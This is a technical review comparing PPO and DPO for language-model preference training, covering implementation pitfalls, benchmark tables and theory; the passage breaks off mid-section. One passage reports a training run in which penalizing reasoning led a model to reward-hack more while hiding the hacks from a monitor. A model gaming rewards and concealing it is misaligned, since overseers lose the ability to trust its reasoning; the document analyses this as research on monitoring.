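PPO computes the probability of each sampled token when it samples the response, again when it computes the KL penalty, and again at each gradient step. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, makes these probabilities differ even when the weights haven't changed. Both OpenAI's 2019 program and the Pythia reproduction switched dropout off.

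Suppose a token has a log-probability of −2.0 under one random selection and −1.7 under another. The ratio is then $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, although the policy has not changed. With a clipping range of 0.2 and a positive advantage, PPO would discard the token's gradient on the first step, when every ratio should be 1. The same random difference would also produce a divergence of 0.3 between two identical models in the KL penalty.

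Sampling temperature can cause a similar mismatch. Programs divide the model's raw outputs (logits) by a temperature before sampling, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. OpenAI's code also divides by the temperature when it computes log-probabilities. Huang, Liu and von Werra left out this second division in what they call an informal test, and the KL divergence rose faster and performance got worse.

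If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, a program sampling at a temperature of 0.7 picks the first one 94.6% of the time. If the update doesn't also divide the logits by 0.7, it computes that token's probability as 88.1%. When every advantage equals 1, the average gradient on the first token's logit is then 0.946 − 0.881 = 0.065 instead of zero. The policy would keep making the likelier token more likely without any evidence that it was better.

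### Padding, end-of-text tokens and unfinished responses

A model ends its response by predicting a special end-of-text token, which it has to learn to do. Many programs also use this token to pad short responses. Because supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, it ignores the end-of-text token in these programs too, and the model never learns to produce it. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend a separate padding token and report that their final models always learned to end their summaries.

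The reward model needs the end-of-text token as well. It computes a number at every position, but its training loss uses only the number at the last one, so the others aren't valid scores. For one summary that ended "leave me alone?", the outputs at the last five positions were −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, and only the last was a valid score. A program that trained the reward model on the end-of-text token but read the score one position too early would have used 0.24. This mistake is easy to make because the code finds the position by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one, which gives a position one too early if padding and end-of-text are the same token. The two reproductions describe this step differently. According to the blog post, OpenAI's 2020 code reads the score just before the end-of-text token, while the later program reads it at that token.

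A response without an end-of-text token has no valid score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues always sampled 53 tokens, discarded everything after the first end-of-text token, and gave a fixed score of −1 to responses that had none. They inferred this rule from the older code and from the behavior of OpenAI's released model, whose summaries always ended properly within 48 tokens.

As in the 2019 program, −1 is a penalty only if finished responses usually score higher. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but the policy may write much worse summaries before PPO training. In two printed examples, the 6.9B reward model scores the 1B SFT model's finished summaries at −3.4 and −4.0. If the value function predicts −3.4, an unfinished response with a score of −1 has an advantage of 2.4, and PPO will make it more likely.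 This apparently did no lasting harm, probably because the SFT model had already learned to stop. In a program that confused padding with end-of-text tokens, the −1 score could have trained the policy not to end its responses.

Padding the prompt on the left instead of the right changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by only 0.0005, but a related mistake with token positions was much more serious. Models number the positions of tokens, and these numbers have to skip the padding. The software library already makes this adjustment when it generates text. According to a comment in the blog post's sample code, passing in adjusted numbers as well made generation collapse.

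### Starting the value function from the reward model

The 2019 program initialized the value function's output layer to zero. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues followed OpenAI's 2020 work and initialized the whole value function as a copy of the reward model. They cite earlier research to support the view that this greatly improves the first policy gradients, but they didn't test the alternative.

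Their own example gives some reason for doubt. The copied value function begins with the reward model's outputs at every position, including those that never entered its training loss. The advantages below assume a final score of 0.65, no KL penalties, and a λ of 0.95:

| Token | Advantage, reward-model start | Advantage, zero start |
|---|---|---|
| "me" | 4.91 | 0.56 |
| "alone" | 4.44 | 0.59 |
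| "?" | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| end of text | 0.41 | 0.65 |

With the copied start, "me" gets 12 times the advantage of the end-of-text token, only because the reward model's meaningless outputs happen to rise toward the end of the summary. Even if the final score had been −3, "me" would have had an advantage of 1.8. Whitening would rescale these numbers but wouldn't remove the pattern.

The distortion shouldn't last. The first of these predictions, −4.63, is about 5.3 points below the final score. Value clipping limits the change to 0.2 per batch, so the prediction could close that gap in about 26 of the run's 1,953 batches. The copied network has also learned to recognize good summaries, which could outweigh the poor start. Only a comparison of the two starting points could show whether it does.

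OpenAI's 2020 paper gives the distribution of the starting weights in the reward model's output layer as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$ for a model of width $d$, while the code has $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Both reproductions report this as a typo in the paper, but the two agree if the paper's second number is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation. A programmer who took the paper's number for a standard deviation would make the starting weights about 45 times too small in a model of width 2,048.

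### Signals of a failing run

Anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the failed 1B runs had succeeded. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) recommend monitoring the policy's perplexity, response length, and KL divergence from the SFT model. They found these more informative about training stability than the reward or loss values.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every sampled token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. A value close to 1 means that the policy has almost stopped varying its responses. Reward is a poor warning signal because it also rises during over-optimization. PPO's loss can be even less useful because, on the first step after sampling, the objective is the average advantage, which whitening over the whole batch sets to zero in both good and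 bad runs.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that constraints on the policy were the key factor in making PPO work. They compared many implementations and combined the effective ones in a version called PPO-max, which they calibrated so that the parts wouldn't interfere with one another. It trained stably for longer than ordinary PPO, and they judged the resulting 7- and 13-billion-parameter models about as well aligned as the 2023 ChatGPT. Because PPO-max changes several things at once, its success is stronger evidence for the combination than for any one component.

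### How different are programs called PPO?

Setting Ivison and colleagues' program beside the two that the reproductions document shows how widely implementations of PPO can differ:

| | OpenAI's 2019 program | Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function's start | output layer at zero | copy of the reward model | copy of the reward model |
| Reward-model scores | mean 0, variance 1 | shifted so that human summaries average 0 | unchanged |
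| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Advantage whitening | yes | yes | yes |

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues took four steps on the same 512 responses, so clipping could take effect. Ivison and colleagues took one step on each fresh batch of 64, so they would have taken eight steps over 512 responses, without any clipping.

The KL penalty differs as well. The 2019 program adapted β during training, whereas Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues set it to 0.05.

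### Which tokens a reward or penalty reaches

Training can change the probabilities of tokens other than the ones a grader reads. In the Pythia reproduction, the reward model scores a response at the end-of-text token, but PPO passes the credit back to every token before it. DPO applies its loss directly to all the tokens of both responses in a preference pair.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that this affects how well DPO learns preferences. They trained models with DPO on the same comparisons as the reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate, and then used the log-ratios as scores. On validation pairs, these scores were less accurate than the reward models' at predicting the human's choice, across all three model sizes and all four seeds. Besides the difference in tokens, they suggest that DPO's β and the difficulty of changing a score by shifting many token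 probabilities at once may explain the lower accuracy. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

A KL penalty on every token can discourage long responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the expected penalty is never negative at any step, so longer responses tend to lose more reward. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.05 and an average divergence of 0.02 per token, a 50-token answer loses 0.05 points and a 1,000-token chain of reasoning loses 1.0, as much as a typical reward for a correct answer. The study added a reward for length to offset this. Without that reward, training produced long, detailed reasoning in some settings but not in others.

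*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more troubling case at Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) became 61% rarer, while features of the solutions typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

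The 61% fall was in the model's use of suspicious words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If hacks as a whole became 26% more common, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Of these, the openly discussed hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, or 10%, while the silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who searched the reasoning only for suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

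In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Ordinary policy-gradient training still updates reasoning tokens when the grader sees only the final answer, because the response's advantage applies to them too. The stable rate of mentions therefore suggests that the harm came from basing the penalty on the reasoning.

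## Why did DPO seem to beat PPO, and what changed when PPO was tuned?

PPO has many details to get right, so a comparison with DPO depends heavily on which PPO implementation it uses. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they compared it with PPO on three tasks, using a different PPO baseline for each.

### Three tasks, three PPO baselines

In the simplest task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a movie review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs for each opening. They then trained PPO with target KL divergences from 3 to 12 and DPO with β from 0.05 to 5, and plotted true reward against KL divergence. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It even beat PPO runs that were trained directly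 on the classifier's reward and so had no reward-model errors.

This was their most careful PPO baseline. They ran one version with a library's default settings and another with normalized rewards, tuned hyperparameters and 1,024 samples per PPO step. The appendix doesn't list the settings they tried. With the true reward, a PPO run that optimized perfectly would have reached the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. PPO therefore lost to DPO because its runs optimized imperfectly, and implementation details affect how well a run optimizes.

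The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which one covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked to value conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4's choices under it agreed better with people's. They tuned DPO's β only a little. Their appendix describes PPO's settings only for the sentiment task, so it is hard to know how strong this PPO run was. When the same two models summarized news articles, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

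The DPO researchers didn't train a PPO model for the third task, single-turn dialogue. They tested a public one that other developers had trained on the same data, and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this stand-in or better, but it was never compared with a working PPO model on this task. On realistic tasks, the case for DPO over PPO therefore rested mainly on summarization.

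### Why open-model builders chose DPO

DPO was attractive even without a clear win because it was easy to program. The appendix to the DPO paper gives the loss in about ten lines of code. Late in 2023, two open models trained with DPO, Zephyr and Tülu 2, did unusually well. Both used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Ivison and colleagues also list Mixtral-Instruct among the strong models that used DPO.

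Lambert's newsletter post at the time, *Do we need RL for RLHF?* (Interconnects), credits the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to their data and hyperparameters rather than to DPO. Lambert thought it was largely chance that these breakthrough models used DPO, and he considered the early evidence inconclusive either way. The successful DPO runs had used learning rates as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷. An Nvidia comparison that slightly favored PPO used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 18 times as high. Poor tuning could therefore make either method look weak.

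### Three changes to PPO

Xu and colleagues started from an open PPO program that already included value clipping and generalized advantage estimation. They then added, in turn, advantage normalization, a larger batch (512 responses instead of 64) and a moving-average reference model. They tested each version on APPS, on the harder programming set CodeContest, and on HH-RLHF, the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues had used. For programming, the reward was 10 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. For dialogue, a reward model not used in training graded the responses.

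They also tested iterative DPO, which collects new responses from the policy, labels them and trains on the resulting pairs. On APPS, they sampled five solutions per problem and labeled them with the tests. If all five were wrong, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

| | HH-RLHF score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest, 1,000 attempts |
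|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | – |

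On APPS, iterative DPO solved almost twice as many introductory problems as baseline PPO, but fewer than PPO with advantage normalization. A comparison with only baseline PPO would have shown a clear win for DPO. However, iterative DPO also did worse than the SFT model it started from, so that win would have meant only that it reduced performance less than baseline PPO did.

On HH-RLHF, baseline PPO already beat both versions of DPO, and all three changes together added only 0.012 to its score. In a small sweep over β, PPO's lowest score (0.629) was still higher than DPO's highest (0.611).

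Advantage normalization accounts for 20.1 of the 26.4 points that PPO gained on introductory problems, and the large batch for only 4.2. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that the large batch brought the most significant benefit, especially on programming. This makes more sense if gains are measured from the SFT model, because normalization only recovered what baseline PPO had lost, and the large batch was the first change to clearly improve on SFT.

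As with reward scaling and value clipping, how much credit each change gets may depend on the order in which the changes were added. Adding the large batch first might have repaired much of the damage. The experiment covers only four of the eight possible combinations.

The gains from PPO also depended on model size. On introductory problems, the full version scored 29.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%. With 13 billion parameters it scored 36.4%, compared with 33.7% for the SFT model, and with 34 billion the lead grew to 5.8 points.

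### What a moving-average reference does

After each update, the program moves the reference model's weights slightly toward the policy's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

If α is 0.99 and the policy moves at a steady pace, the reference trails it by about 100 updates. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves rather than how far it can move from the SFT model. Xu and colleagues argue that a frozen reference holds the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. Their results fit this explanation, since the moving average added 3.4 points on interview problems and almost nothing on dialogue.

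A lower β with a frozen reference would also have let the policy move further. In a sweep on a 13-billion-parameter model, a β of 0.1 worked better than 0.05 or 0, but the default run in that sweep appears to have included the moving average. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether the moving average had any effect that a weaker penalty would not have had.

### One dataset, many DPO results

DPO's results can vary a lot on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They trained Llama 2 7B and measured safety and helpfulness with the dataset's official evaluation models. Helpfulness was scored relative to Beaver, the dataset's official chat model, which was set at 0.

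| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after more SFT, on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
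| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after more SFT, on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

DPO's safety rate ranged from 55.4% to 99.9%, depending on the starting model, the filtering and the number of rounds. In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues used the DPO model with both filters, which was fairly safe but not very helpful. The version with one filter was more helpful than PPO from the Alpaca model, but much less safe. PPO after the extra SFT was more helpful than any DPO version, and its safety rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the best. Much of DPO's weakness here came from its data and starting model, but fixing those didn't remove PPO's advantage.

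PPO was also sensitive to the data. With both filters, its safety rate was 94.9% and its helpfulness fell to −8.04, so DPO did better on both measures. Xu and colleagues explain that every remaining pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, so the reward model learned only about safety and the policy learned to refuse. The PPO run apparently started from the Alpaca model and the DPO run from the one with more SFT, so the comparison isn't exact. The result is still an exception to their claim that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases.

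### How well tuned was DPO?

Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO and three values of β, from 0.05 to 0.2, but kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶. In their own search, Ivison and colleagues settled on half that learning rate and a β of 0.01, well below Xu and colleagues' range. Xu and colleagues also kept the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation data, but ran DPO for a fixed number of passes. More tuning might therefore have improved the DPO results, though by how much is unclear.

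The CodeContest result is the most suspicious. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved 0.0% of the test problems, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO solved 22.4%. Xu and colleagues observed that the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets of code. When a model loses all its ability in one pass over the data, the training run has probably failed. DPO may typically fail this way on data from other sources, but a lower learning rate might also have prevented the failure. Until someone tries that, the 0.0% is weak evidence about what DPO can do. Iterative DPO scored 3.2% on the same test, also far below the SFT model.

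The dialogue result is also less certain than the reward-model scores suggest. Across 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters also favored PPO, by 45% to 29%.

### Can DPO favor responses it has never seen?

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that DPO has bad solutions that PPO excludes. Suppose there are three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of exactly 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two the probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

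$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right)$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that gives the first response probability 0.1 and the unseen third response probability 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss. PPO can't reach this policy, because giving any probability to a response that the reference model never produces makes the KL divergence infinite.

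A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, and Rafailov and colleagues assume in their proof that every reference probability is positive. Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. DPO's loss still depends only on $b/a$, so it doesn't constrain the third response's probability, but PPO's guarantee no longer holds. If the reward model scores the third response the same as the first, and much higher than the second, PPO's optimum gives the third about 2%. If the reward model mistakenly scores the third response 0.61 higher than the first, and β is 0.1, the optimum gives it 90%. The comparison in the data doesn't rule out that error, because it doesn't include the third response.

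Even if a bad solution exists, training may not find it. If each response has its own adjustable logit, the gradient of DPO's loss raises the first logit, lowers the second by the same amount and doesn't change the third. Starting from the reference model, this makes the third response less likely. DPO can make it more likely only if the responses share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

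Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses at low probabilities even though its reward model overrated some of them. The methods probably differed because only PPO's KL penalty covers responses outside the data. The practical concern therefore doesn't depend on the zero probability, but this evidence shows only a tendency in a toy experiment.

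### Five datasets with both methods tuned

Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods in pilot runs. For DPO, they tried three values of β and three learning rates. For PPO, they tried four KL coefficients, several batch sizes and up to three passes over the prompts. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, using the same labeled data for both methods, and averaged the scores from 11 benchmarks in six categories.

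| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. The reported p < 0.05 matches the result of a paired t-test on the five dataset averages. That test treats the datasets as the source of variation, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with a new random seed.

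The averages by category are less consistent. PPO was ahead of DPO by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. The coding advantage appears with all five datasets. The safety advantage comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where training lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average. Most of the reasoning advantage comes from Nectar. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to work through a problem step by step without being shown how, which may have helped them on reasoning tasks.

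The data mattered much more than the algorithm. DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets, nine times PPO's average lead over DPO. Lambert, a co-author of the study, writes in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback added 2.9 points and replacing DPO with PPO added another 1.2.

Lambert also mentions having less success with PPO on base models other than Llama 2. In the study's one test with Llama 3, PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion one, compared with DPO's 64.1. (These scores come from the results table, which contradicts the text's claim that DPO did better.) With extra math and coding prompts, however, the PPO score fell to 58.9, whereas the same prompts had lowered the Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points. The researchers had kept the hyperparameters from Llama 2, so PPO may have needed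 retuning for Llama 3.

### Why did a batch of 64 work?

Ivison and colleagues got these results with batches of 64, the size that Xu and colleagues blamed for poor performance. The two PPO setups differed in other ways that could explain this:

| | Xu and colleagues, programming | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalization | missing from the baseline | yes |
| Policy's learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
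| Passes over the prompts | 16 | 1 |
| Reward | 10 or 0 | graded score |

The evidence against small batches is also weaker than it looks. With advantage normalization, the 34-billion-parameter model trained on batches of 64 solved 38.1% of introductory problems, about the same as the SFT model. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with batches of 64 scored 33.7%, the same as the SFT model in the paper's results table, although Xu and colleagues cite this run as another example of harm. In slides for the paper, they put the gain from increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 at about 10%, which is roughly right only as a relative increase, from 33.7% to 36.4%.

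The learning rate is a likely cause. Small batches give noisy gradients, and a learning rate ten times higher lets that noise move the policy further. Xu and colleagues may therefore have shown only that batches of 64 work poorly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

Sparse rewards make small batches even noisier. If 2% of the sampled programs pass their tests, 27% of 64-sample batches will give the policy no correct program to learn from. With 512 samples, this almost never happens. A reward model gives every response a different score, so even a small batch contains useful comparisons.

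"Batch size" can also refer to two different numbers. One is how many responses the program samples before it starts updating, and the other is how many it uses for each gradient step. Xu and colleagues split 512 responses into four, so each step used 128. When Ivison and colleagues increased their batch from 64 to 512, they still used 64 responses per step. They were trying to save time, since sampling took more than 95% of it:

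| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Responses per gradient step | Steps per batch | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 64 | 8 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 128 | 8 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

They conclude that sampling more responses per prompt, which puts more responses in each gradient step, recovers most of the lost performance. But the scores follow the number of steps per batch more closely. With one step per batch, every response comes from the current policy, whereas with eight, the last step uses responses from a policy that is seven updates old. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that fresh responses mattered at least as much as large gradient batches.

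PPO programs normally compute the old probabilities and value predictions once per batch. With batches of 512 prompts, this severely destabilized training because the value function didn't learn fast enough to give reliable advantages. Ivison and colleagues therefore recomputed the probabilities and value predictions before each gradient step. The recomputed "old" probabilities equal the current ones, so clipping never takes effect, and their large-batch runs did not test ordinary PPO.

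### What might remain after tuning

Even with perfect tuning, PPO would have two advantages over ordinary DPO. It trains on new responses from the current model, and it has a separate reward model that can score them.

Iterative DPO gives some idea of how much fresh responses contribute. On HH-RLHF it closed 63% of the gap between DPO and Xu and colleagues' best PPO. On SafeRLHF it matched PPO's safety but not its helpfulness, and on programming it failed to improve the SFT model. Iterative DPO also needs a reward model or a set of tests to label the new responses, so these results don't separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the labels.

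A reward model also lets PPO train on prompts without preference data. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 46% to 62%. Across all benchmarks, though, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with the larger one added only 0.6 points.

Theory can help show when such differences should matter. The original derivation of DPO implies that both methods have the same optimum, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this holds only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the human-preferred response the higher probability. That can fail when the reference model strongly favors the other response. Suppose the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are −4, a probability of 1.8% against the alternative.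 If the preferred response's true score is 0.2 higher than the alternative's and β is 0.1, the RLHF optimum raises the log-odds by 2, to −2. That is a probability of only 12%, so the optimal policy still favors the response that people like less.

But DPO has the same optimum here. A score difference of 0.2 means people choose the better response 55% of the time. With labels in that proportion, DPO's loss is lowest when the log-odds have risen by exactly 2. Yang and colleagues' equations give this result without the extra condition. Their example shows that either method can leave a bad preference in place if the reference model is poor enough, but it doesn't explain why one method would beat the other.

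Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) give a more useful account in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and study what happens when a network can't represent its target. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | equal | DPO at least as good |
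| Policy can't | RLHF at least as good | either can win |

If only the policy is too weak, RLHF still learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO fits the comparisons directly, and the policy that fits them best may not have the highest value. Shi and colleagues prove that training DPO on fresh responses doesn't always fix this. If only the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward. DPO avoids this problem because it has no separate reward model.

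They expect the policy to be the weaker part more often than the reward model, because its target is more complicated. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reference model picks A or B as the first with equal probability. It then produces a good second token 90% of the time after A, but only 10% of the time after B. The reward is 1 for a good second token and 0 for a bad one. A reward model only has to recognize a good second token. With β = 1, the optimal policy also has to raise A's probability to 68%, a number that depends on how often the reference model produces a good token after A and after B. In a long response, the policy has to learn an adjustment like this at every token.

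For the same reason, DPO may need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a reward model that uses this sparsity shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 20 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about seven times larger, ignoring constants.

However, the reward model achieves this rate only with an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is usually too slow to compute. A practical alternative has a guarantee of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$. With a million comparisons, the practical guarantee is 0.012 and DPO's rate is 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a reward model trained in a practical way would do better than DPO.

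In experiments, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and found that a reward model learned preferences better than DPO did, especially with little data. The Pythia reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work had found a similar gap in accuracy. Shi and colleagues also weakened one network at a time by freezing some of its layers. RLHF outperformed DPO when the policy was weakened, and DPO did better when the reward model was weakened, as the theory predicts.

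The theory is harder to apply to the earlier comparisons. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win on the movie-review task to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat the PPO runs that trained on the true reward. Shi and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues' results as evidence that RLHF wins with a perfect reward signal. But on APPS, baseline PPO had the same nearly perfect signal as the improved version and solved 18.0% of introductory problems, while iterative DPO solved 34.2%. The theorems for unlimited data assume that each method reaches its optimum, and baseline PPO evidently didn't.

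## Which rankings survive when many algorithms are compared under the same conditions?

Xu et al. and Ivison et al. concentrated on DPO and PPO. Later studies ran many more algorithms in a single program with the same starting models, so differences between codebases could not explain the results. Few rankings held across these studies, and most changed with the model, the task or the settings. There were two partial exceptions. Versions of GRPO did well in the two largest studies, and SimPO, the DPO variant that averages log-probabilities over tokens, has usually beaten DPO on chat benchmarks with models of 7 billion parameters or more.

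### Seventeen algorithms on one grid

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs at Google. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers in dialogue. For each algorithm, they varied three settings with three values each, for 27 combinations. Two of the settings were always the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty, and the third depended on the algorithm.

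A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each method's best model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient without clipping, and its baseline version first subtracts an expected reward from the actual reward. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed value. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses.

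Spangher and colleagues report that IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N consistently performed best. On dialogue, however, PPO did better than IPO and best-of-N, with a smaller judge as well. Only five methods beat PPO on both tasks: GRPO, online DPO, the two versions of REINFORCE, and RSO, which uses rejection sampling.

With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two win rates has a margin of 9 or 10. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is well above that margin. The leads of 8 to 10 points on dialogue are borderline, especially with so many methods in the table. The order among the top few methods could easily be due to chance.

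Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always gave the better response would win only about 70% of the comparisons. GRPO's 75% and the several scores of 69% would then require nearly perfect models, so the mistakes probably weren't random. The judge and the main reward model are both Gemma models, and they may share preferences that people don't have.

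### What the grid left out

For 16 of the algorithms on three training tasks (the third used a rule-based reward for summaries), 33 of the 48 best learning rates were 10⁻⁷, the lowest value tried, and none was 10⁻⁵, the highest. Many methods might therefore have done better with an even lower rate, and some might have improved more than others. Nine of the best rates were 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't in the stated search grid.

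PPO's third setting was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. High temperatures make unlikely tokens much more common. Suppose that at each position a model gives one sensible token a probability of 99% and one bad token a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 1, a 50-token summary has a 61% chance of containing no bad token. At a temperature of 2, the chance is below 1%.

REINFORCE had the same third setting, temperature, so that alone doesn't explain why it beat PPO. But PPO has many more settings that affect the result, including the clipping range, the $\lambda$ of advantage estimation, the number of passes over each batch, and the value function's learning rate and starting weights. The sweep covered none of these, and the paper doesn't report their values. The 27 trials therefore covered a much larger share of the important settings for REINFORCE than for PPO.

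Spangher and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker results to its heavy regularization. They didn't vary the clipping range, so their experiment can't rule out poor tuning as the cause.

The DPO in this comparison is online, unlike the version that Rafailov and colleagues published. The values tested for β include 0, which did best on both summarization tasks. In the published loss, a β of 0 would multiply every log-ratio by zero, fix the loss at 0.69 and stop all learning, so the setting must mean something else in this program. The result supports a kind of online preference training, but it can't show whether ordinary DPO beats PPO.

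### Four model sizes in one program

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, varied the model size as well. Li put 51 algorithms into a program called OXRL and tested eight of them on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models in about 240 runs, including a separate study of DPO variants. The models trained on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, and the scores below are their accuracy on the 1,319 test problems:

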